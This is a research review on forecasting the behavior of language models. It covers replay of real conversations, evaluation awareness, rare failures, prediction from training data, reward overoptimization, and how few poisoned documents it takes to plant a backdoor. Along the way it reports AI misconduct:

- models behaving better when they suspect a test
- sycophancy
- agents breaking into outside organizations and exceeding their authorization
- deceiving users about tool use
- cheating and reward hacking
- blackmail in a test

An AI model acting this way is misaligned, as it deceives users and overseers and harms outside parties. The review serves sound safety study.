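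Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how readily models classify a conversation as a test in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*. They had GPT-5 write pairs of passages, one in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, and one in the style of an ordinary user. They gave these to several models and asked whether the conversation was a test. Even when the standing instructions stated that the model was in real use, the probability of answering "test" ranged from 15% to 55%. The researcher style raised it by 13 to 27 percentage points. In another experiment, versions of models that reason before answering detected tests 9 to 31 percentage points more often than versions that don't.

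The models were right that these conversations were tests, but asking a model whether it is being tested hints that it is. The figures therefore don't show how often a model would classify an ordinary conversation as a test if nobody raised the subject.

A model's recognizing a test makes a forecast less accurate only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it doesn't recognize as tests and in none of those it does. If it never mistakes a real user for a tester, it will misbehave in 2% of real conversations, but in a smaller share of test conversations if it recognizes any of them.

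| Share of test conversations that the model recognizes | Misbehavior in the tests | Misbehavior in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 55% | 0.9% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 2% |

If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 55% of tests, the tests understate the rate of bad behavior by a factor of about two. That error is no larger than the differences between judges that Gupta and colleagues found. If the model recognizes 99% of tests, the factor is 100. Reasoning models recognize tests more often, so the error may grow as models improve.

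It isn't certain whether tests make models look better or worse than they will be after release. Many researchers interpret a gap between monitored and unmonitored behavior as scheming, in which the model hides its goals so that nobody will change them. Baek and colleagues propose that models may instead be trying to please the researchers, who find misbehavior interesting. They argue that a scheming model should behave well when it suspects a test, but models misbehave in experiments even when they show signs of suspecting one. When they fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic, the models also became more sensitive to cues that they were being tested. They acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might not trust these cues, and that current methods of looking inside a model can't distinguish the two explanations.

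A forecaster needs to know which explanation is right. Bad behavior will be more common in use than in tests if models hide it during tests, and less common if they put it on for researchers.

### Failures too rare for a test to find

The worst behavior may also be too rare to appear in any test. If a chatbot does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000, a test with 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. With a million conversations a day, the chatbot would do it about ten times a day. The developer would need about 300,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

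If researchers test a model in 10,000 conversations and find no failures, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would still produce about 300 failures daily.

This arithmetic assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. If a failure depends on a trigger, as in the experiments with insecure code, testers won't find it in any number of conversations that lack the trigger. People who try to make a model fail can find some triggers, but the number they find doesn't indicate how often users will come across them.

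### What developers failed to foresee

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company started to withdraw the update three days later. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released it. None of the tests used to decide the release measured sycophancy.

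The information OpenAI needed existed before the release. The experts' unease was vague, but it predicted the model's behavior better than the scores did. The incident also resembles a mild form of emergent misalignment, since the company was trying to make the model's replies more satisfying and also made it less candid. This side effect was easier to foresee, though, because people often rate flattery highly.

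In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that OpenAI identified its agents as the likely culprits only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes the intrusion as one of several cases of models taking unauthorized actions. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

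Parts of this were predictable. OpenAI had treated its leading models as highly capable at hacking since February, and GPT-5.6 Sol had already cheated often in METR's tests. OpenAI could have expected from those facts that a model would break rules during a hacking test, but it failed to foresee that the test wouldn't contain the model. Unlike in the problems above, the harm came from the test itself rather than from a gap between the test and real use.

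Two months later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authorization. The tests found the problem before the public did, but planning an October release implied a forecast that the model would be fit for it, and that forecast was wrong. After the events of July, a naive baseline would have correctly predicted that OpenAI's next model would also overstep its limits.

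A list like this can't show how often developers are wrong about behavior, because people write about surprises and rarely about models that behave as expected. OpenAI said it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launch, and few people remember the others. Most releases produce no reported incident. Fine-tuning experiments have the same problem. Betley's result became famous, but only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested showed a broad side effect on both seeds.

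To measure how predictable behavior is, researchers would have to write down forecasts for a set of releases, including uneventful ones, and score them all. Even a high hit rate could be misleading, because a forecast that nothing terrible will happen is nearly always right but fails when an accurate forecast would be most useful.

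## Methods for forecasting behavior and how accurate they are

OpenAI has begun to forecast how often its chatbots will misbehave and to check the forecasts after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls the method deployment simulation. The developer takes conversations that people had with the current model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. Other researchers try to forecast behavior before training, by examining the training data.

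### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor reads the replies and looks for kinds of misbehavior that aren't yet on the developer's list.
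4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the grading instructions for each kind, and counts. If the grader flags 12 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

In the formula B = f(M, S, C), the replay uses the new model as M, takes C from real users, and copies S, the product's instructions and tools, as closely as possible. It stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model or where the conversation would go next. Williams and colleagues tried replaying several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

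The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series reasoning models, between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out enterprise customers, other companies' products and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, including forbidden content, such as sexual material, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving a user about having used a tool. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader.

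The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the fairest test because the researchers finalized them before looking at the real rates, although they used software they had updated after the model came out. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### How close the forecasts came

Before releasing a model, a developer may mainly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. When the real rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time across all the tracked categories. OpenAI's older tests use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and cover only forbidden content. In the categories both methods cover, the replay got the direction right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, which is barely better than chance.

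Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the real ones. Across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehavior are many times more common than others. A forecaster who knew only which were common and which were rare would also get a high correlation.

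The no-change baseline, which predicts that the new model will have the same rates as the previous one, is a harder test. Williams and colleagues hypothesized in advance that the replay would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, but the data didn't support that (p = 0.66). The replay did beat the older tests, though the difference was barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.047).

| GPT-5.4 categories | Replay beat the previous model's rates | Replay beat the older tests |
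|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |

The replay looks good in the second row partly because of how the table divides the categories. A forecast of no change is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the second row and by less than that in the third. A developer also can't know before release which categories belong in which row. Still, the replay can often show that a problem is about to get worse, which a no-change forecast can never do.

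The replay was least accurate on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the users and the model the same as in real use, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay software and the real product. These differences caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the replay system generated replies differently from the live one, and they say they have since fixed it. Showing whether the fix worked will require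 comparing forecasts with real use for another release.

Some of the error may be impossible to remove because a model's rate of misbehavior changes over time. Rates typically varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases. OpenAI changes the standing instructions and makes other adjustments after launch, and users' habits shift too. A single rate for GPT-5.4 is therefore an average over a period in which the rate was changing. Williams and colleagues think that using only the latest conversations would help.

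### What the replay can find

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new misbehavior in ChatGPT across these releases. The automated auditor found the behavior in a replay for GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have learned about it before the release. The no-change baseline could not have predicted it, since no earlier model showed the behavior. But this is a single, fairly common behavior, and the researchers ran the check after they knew about it.

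Replaying real messages also avoids most of the problem of evaluation awareness. A detector model classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each older kind of test. The replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three of the researchers' measures of awareness.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to outside tools, and the results depend on files and servers that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from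 that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of some services.

They then asked a third model to tell the real session from the simulated one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would be chance. This tests realism directly and forecasting only indirectly. The third model was also built on GPT-5.4, the same model that invented the responses, so the two may have had the same weaknesses.

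Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. This is better than one might expect, given that WildChat users were talking to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect deception. Without it, the average error on the misaligned-action categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

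### Failures too rare to replay

Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million. The chance is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%

A replay would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A replay of one million conversations would also badly overestimate the failure's rate, because the researchers add half a case to every count when comparing rates, to avoid rates of zero. The estimate would be 0.5 per million if the failure never appeared, which is five times the true rate, and 1.5 per million if it appeared once, which is 15 times the true rate.

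One remedy they suggest is to replay more of the riskier conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose that one in 10 million conversations contains a failure, and that all the failures occur in the 1% of conversations about chemistry. The failure rate among chemistry conversations is then one in 100,000, so a million of them would contain about ten failures. Multiplying the observed rate by 1% gives the overall rate. This method requires knowing which conversations are riskier, and replaying only chemistry conversations would miss any failures elsewhere.

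In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a different remedy, based on extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They look at how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behavior, even if it never does so in the test. A developer can work this out for a particular reply by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the reply's tokens. The highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows, and it tends to rise in a predictable way. If Q(n) is the highest probability among n prompts, then

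−log Q(n) ≈ c / n^k

where c and k come from fitting the most dangerous prompts in the test. The left side is the same penalty that goes into the training loss, so this is another power law. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts cuts the penalty by a third:

| Prompts | Lowest penalty on the bad reply | Highest chance of the bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 20.7 | 1 in a billion |
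| 1,000 (tested) | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

The developer in this example would almost certainly not see the bad reply while testing 1,000 prompts, but could still predict that a million prompts would include one with a real chance of producing it. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The behaviors they forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power.

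The extrapolation assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. People trying to break a model don't write typical prompts, and if a behavior depends on a trigger that the test prompts never contain, the fitted curve may give no sign of it. The approach also needs a definite description of the behavior, so it can estimate the risk of a known failure but can't discover a new one.

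### Forecasting from the training data

A replay requires a finished model, so the developer has already paid for the training and must repair the model or start again if the forecast is unfavorable. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict misalignment from the training examples before fine-tuning. They were responding to emergent misalignment, which developers currently discover only after training.

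One benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy, deception and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the user wanted). Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a given failure mode significantly more common. The increase must also exceed the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in that model.

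Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure mode in one field, written so that a safety filter wouldn't catch them. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of post-training data, some left clean and some with bad examples making up 10%, 25% or 50% of the total.

The forecasting system uses four signals:

- The base rate is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs, since some failures are much easier to cause than others.
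- The coherence score measures how consistently the dataset pushes a model toward the failure mode in question. An AI agent samples the dataset and writes a report on what is wrong with it, and a second AI reader scores the report.
- The spillover score is the highest coherence score that the dataset gets for any of the 16 failure modes. It had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.
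- The model's susceptibility is how often it already chose the bad answer before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of the signals into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on the 12 weaker models and tested the regression on the five strongest, using datasets that were also new to it. It relies mostly on the spillover score, so it has mainly learned that generally corrupting datasets have broad effects. That fits the research on emergent misalignment but doesn't help much in predicting which failure will appear.

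On 426 test questions, the system's AUROC was 0.80 and its Brier score was 0.134. The failure emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting a 22% chance would have given a Brier score of about 0.17, modestly worse than the system's.

Leading AI models did much worse when researchers simply asked them for a forecast, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Models that forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.45. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four signals, its AUROC rose to 0.785, almost as good as the full system's, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than answering 22% every time. GPT-5.6 Sol could use the signals to rank the cases but not to estimate how likely the failures were. The regression had the advantage of learning from thousands of scored outcomes.

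Training on more of these outcomes may not help much, because the system's accuracy rose quickly with the first few hundred training questions and leveled off at about 1,000.

### What the multiple-choice measure leaves out

Chen and colleagues use 200 multiple-choice questions to decide whether a failure mode has emerged. In one, a user says that investing their entire savings in high-risk assets is a bold and smart move. Three options advise caution and one praises the user's instinct. A model that chooses the praise more often after fine-tuning counts as more sycophantic.

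Multiple-choice testing is inexpensive and repeatable, which matters for a benchmark with thousands of cases, but it differs from real use. The model chooses among replies that somebody else has written, and might write something else on its own. The questions don't measure how often users raise such subjects, how a long conversation might make a model less cautious, or what an agent would do with access to files and email. The result also records only whether the failure became more common, so a forecast of 90% means that an increase is very likely, but the increase could be small.

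Chen and colleagues also encountered this problem. They used the forecasting signals to find and remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter. Models fine-tuned on the remaining data did better on the multiple-choice questions than models fine-tuned on the full data. They then tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds open-ended conversations with a model. Bad behavior increased by 0.09 with the filtered data and 0.13 with the full data, but the margins of error overlapped.

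Removing training examples had even less effect in Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They looked for the examples behind habits of the open model OLMo, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users "your feelings are valid". They removed those examples and retrained the model, and most of the habits hardly changed.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) may give part of the reason. Developers often fine-tune a new model on replies written by an older "teacher" model. Google's Gemini had picked up odd traits from this kind of training, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the replies got rid of these traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The traits apparently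 passed to Gemini through replies that didn't visibly display them. A forecaster who only checks the data for bad content would miss this, and would do better to find out which model wrote the replies.

The fine-tuning experiments may also be easier to forecast than ordinary post-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tuning left obvious internal traces of the training content in models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data removed most of these traces. The researchers suspect that overfitting causes them, and warn that such models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by including real post-training data, but every dataset in their benchmark is small and none of the training uses reinforcement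 learning.

### Measuring traits inside the model

Some researchers forecast behavior from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues described persona vectors, directions in these numbers that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To find one, they take the average activations when a model displays the trait and subtract the average when it doesn't.

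A persona vector can then measure how far a dataset would push a model toward the trait. In a toy example with only two activations, suppose that the direction for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8). A reply in the training data produces activations of (3, 4), and the reply that the model would have written produces (2, 1). Their positions along the direction are

training reply: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

model's own reply: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

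The training reply is 3 units more sycophantic than the one the model would have written. If most of the dataset is like this, fine-tuning will probably make the model more sycophantic. In experiments on small open models, changes in a model's traits after fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along these directions, and the measure could flag both whole datasets and single examples before fine-tuning.

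OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests that the directions influence behavior as well as correlate with it. Directly strengthening the internal pattern behind GPT-4o's toxic persona made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better.

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, claims similar success with preference data, which consists of pairs of replies with one marked as better. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* says the company can accurately predict which behaviors training on such data will strengthen or weaken. Ai2, the institute whose open models and data Goodfire used, also describes the work as predicting changes in behavior. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes the evidence more cautiously, as a correlation between the features the data favors and the changes in the model.

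These methods require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't use them on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers also have to choose which traits to measure. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* makes this criticism of a related method, which predicts that a model will become fond of a particular animal only if the researcher thinks to ask about its favorite animal.

### Predicting how one trait affects another

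In autumn 2026, a research group ran a contest on the more general question of how training a model to have more or less of one trait changes its other traits. According to *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026), the group had fine-tuned models toward and away from each of 24 traits and measured the effects on all 24. Before publishing the results, the group invited people to submit either predicted numbers or a written theory, which Claude turned into numbers.

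The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes. Measurement noise limited the highest possible score to about 0.85. The 16 entries, including the group's own, scored between 0.19 and 0.36, while an uninformative entry would have scored within about 0.05 of zero. All the theories therefore contained some truth, but the best scored less than half the maximum.

It is unclear which entry won the contest. An outside entry called Quine initially led with 0.36, but it had left 672 predictions blank, and the scoring program ignored them. When the organizers counted each blank as a prediction of no change, as they had intended, Quine fell to 0.28 and fifth place, and an entry based on human psychology led with 0.30. The differences among the top entries are within the margin of error, so the contest is better evidence that the problem is hard than that any particular theory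 is right.

Forecasters may soon have more data to learn from. Transluce, a nonprofit that trains specialized models to answer questions about other models' behavior, lists two studies from November 2026 on its *Research* page. One is on scaling laws for predicting the effects of fine-tuning, and the other is on mass-producing training data with surprising side effects. A large supply of such datasets would help, since Chen and colleagues had only 32, some of which were different mixtures of the same data.

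### Where the forecasts work

The best behavior forecasts so far are much less accurate than forecasts of the loss. Replays with OpenAI's own data were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, while fitted curves typically predict the loss to within about 4%. The replays also had advantages that a forecaster won't always have.

Williams and colleagues could forecast GPT-5.4's behavior from a similar earlier model, GPT-5.2, which had similar users and tools. The no-change baseline did so well because the two models misbehaved about as often in many categories. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Researchers can't learn from old conversations how a model will misuse a tool that the old model didn't have. Chen and colleagues also had similar models to forecast from, but the match was weaker. They predicted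 the behavior of stronger models from weaker ones that had gone through the same kind of fine-tuning.

The four releases came within about eight months, so the replayed conversations were never very old. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations, which were at least a year older than the models being tested, were worse, though those conversations also came from a different group of users. None of the replay experiments tried to forecast behavior two or three releases ahead, and it isn't obvious how anyone could, since the method needs the finished model.

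Replaying conversations forecasts frequent behaviors more accurately than rare ones, because the random error in a count of events is roughly the square root of the count. In a replay of 100,000 conversations, the typical random error is about 3% for a behavior that occurs 1,000 times per 100,000, 17% for one that occurs 35 times, and about 70% for one that occurs twice. If the rate is below about 0.7 per 100,000, most replays of that size won't contain the behavior at all. The extreme-value method can forecast rarer behaviors, but only if the prompts people write after release resemble the ones in the test.

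The most serious incidents of 2026 met none of these conditions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working together in a hacking test with the usual restrictions turned off, and no log of ordinary ChatGPT conversations contains anything similar. OpenAI could have used a replay to estimate how often the same model would mislead a user about a web search.

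## Cases where the order does not hold

Forecasts of behavior have been much less accurate than forecasts of the loss, but that alone doesn't show behavior is harder to predict. The forecasters had different information, looked different distances ahead, and forecast quantities that change by different amounts. Some behaviors also follow curves about as regular as the loss curve.

### A common yardstick

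The error ratio from the benchmark forecasts, which compares a forecast's error with the error of assuming no change, can also be used for loss and behavior. For a fair comparison, the forecasters should also have the same information and make their forecasts equally far ahead of the result.

Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, provides a good test case for predicting loss. Its *About Delphi* describes a family of models that share one training recipe. Marin fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although it relied on models with 300 times less compute. Hoffmann's constants imply a loss of about 2.00 for the largest model and 2.42 for one with 300 times less compute, so assuming the loss would not change between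 them would have given an error of roughly 21%.

| Forecast | What the forecasters had | Error, compared with assuming no change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the largest Delphi model | Smaller models with the same recipe | 0.2% against about 21% | 0.01 |
| Best scores on four benchmarks at the end of 2025 | Earlier models' scores | 10 points against 30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4's rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior | The finished model and old conversations | No better on average | About 1 |

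The usual order holds in this table, but the ratios aren't really comparable. Marin knew the size, text and recipe of the model it was about to train, while people who forecast the 2025 benchmark scores had to guess what every company would build. An equivalent loss forecast would be for the lowest loss that any laboratory will reach on a fixed text by the end of next year. That would require predicting budgets and new training methods, and a scaling law can't help with either. Capabilities can also be forecast for a planned model. Gadre and colleagues did this well for average error on 17 tasks, and Marin uses the Delphi models in the same way to forecast scores on MMLU, GSM8K and a coding test.

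The no-change baseline is also much harder to beat when a quantity changes little. It did well on GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates for this reason, and the same can happen with the loss. Hoffmann's constants imply that a Marin successor trained with 1.5 times the compute would have only 0.9% lower loss. A forecast with the typical 4% error would then have about four times the error of assuming no change. Forecast errors should be smaller for such a small increase in compute, but retraining the same model can change its loss by up to 3.5%.

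Relative error also makes loss forecasts look more accurate, because most of the loss is a floor that training cannot remove. For the largest Delphi model, the part above Hoffmann's floor is about 0.30. A 4% error in the total loss is 0.08, or about a quarter of the part that training can change. That is still better than OpenAI's replays, which were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, but the gap is much smaller than it first appears.

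### Training against an imperfect judge

Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second model that has learned to score replies from people's comparisons of them. The scores only approximate what people want, so training too hard for high scores makes the replies worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and recorded how the gold model scored the results.

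One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the smaller reward model picks its favorite. The gold score followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in the gold score. d is the distance the optimization has moved the model from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

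| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and report that its predictions were accurate. This was a real forecast, but it extended the distance only 1.3 times, even though it used 60 times as many replies. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula worked, with log d in place of the second d. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict how high the gold score would get with reward models of different sizes.

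The smaller reward model's own scores were harder to fit. The researchers couldn't find a satisfactory formula for them, and their fits predicted scores that were too low at large distances. Training loss is easy to forecast partly because training optimizes it directly, but here the scores being optimized directly were the less predictable ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

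Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the gain is roughly proportional to

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization stops helping, and extra data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling by about 41%. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. That measures how well the formula fits results they already had, so it is weaker evidence than Gao's test at n = 60,000.

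These laws predict how much the replies will get worse, but not in what way. The same drop in the gold score could come from replies that are too long or that flatter the user. The gold score is also an average of scores given by another model, so it misses any difference between that model's judgments and people's. Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may stop holding once models are capable enough to manipulate the judge.

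### How many poisoned documents a backdoor takes

An attacker can publish documents that teach a model to misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption the attack would get harder as models grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data, each document containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and repeated each combination with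 three random seeds. They then checked whether the trigger made the model write gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed a fixed percentage of the training tokens, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. The no-change forecast, that the number of documents needed stays the same as models grow, was right, and the more sophisticated assumption of a fixed percentage was wrong by a factor of about 20.

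The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But "near-constant" describes the pretraining results only roughly, because they tested just three amounts of poisoned documents. The threshold could be 110 documents for one model size and 240 for another. The backdoors were also simple, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training.

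### Other trends with model size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) tested whether the effort needed to make a model safe also follows scaling laws. His preregistered reanalysis of public data on small Pythia text classifiers found that the compute needed to get an attack's success rate below 10% grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times the compute (plausible range 2.6 to 6). In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. The result for sycophancy was inconclusive under the rule he had set in advance.

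*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) fitted straight lines to the scores of models that plan actions for robots. For each tenfold increase in model size, the share of workable plans rose by 26.8 percentage points and the share of safe plans by 12.0 points. A measure of whether the model was trying to be safe rose by 4.5 points. A forecaster could predict that measure fairly well by assuming it barely changes with model size.

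Such trends may hold only for one experimental setup. *SpecBench* (2026) found less reward hacking by coding agents built on stronger models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked rewards less, but that the amount of hacking depended heavily on the design of the reward. Canale cites an earlier study in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards that weaker agents didn't. A forecaster who knew only that the next model would be larger couldn't tell from these results whether it would hack rewards more or less.

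### Behaviors that developers choose

A developer can also make a behavior predictable by training the model to do it. If a company wants its chatbot to refuse requests for sexual content, it can write a rule and train the model on examples until it refuses. The company can then predict with some confidence that the model will refuse a plainly worded request of that kind.

A forecast that a model will refuse what its developer trained it to refuse is as much a prediction as a loss forecast, since both depend on control over training. OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4, for example, depended on the stable training methods it had built. Forecasts of controlled outcomes can still be wrong, just as someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and predicts that the room will be at 20 degrees in an hour will be wrong if the heating breaks.

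However, a developer that trains a model until it refuses 99% of test requests hasn't made a successful forecast, because the 99% only reflects when training stopped. The forecast is about what happens with real users, and it can be poor even for behaviors the developer has explicitly forbidden. Williams and colleagues found that when the rate of some forbidden content changed substantially, OpenAI's older tests predicted the direction in only 7 of 13 cases, while replays got 12 right. If the cases were independent, random guessing would get at least 12 right about once in 600 attempts, though several of the cases may reflect the same few releases.

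A developer can also train only against behavior it has identified. Canale planted a backdoor in Qwen models and could remove it with 128 to 256 examples when the safety training included the trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. Other people can also undo the developer's choice. Canale cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards.

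### When a loss forecast misleads

Loss can also be the harder thing to predict if the training recipe changes. The loss prediction for Meta's largest OPT model was off by 37%. Across all the model families that Choshen and colleagues studied, assuming no change in loss gave an average error about half as large.

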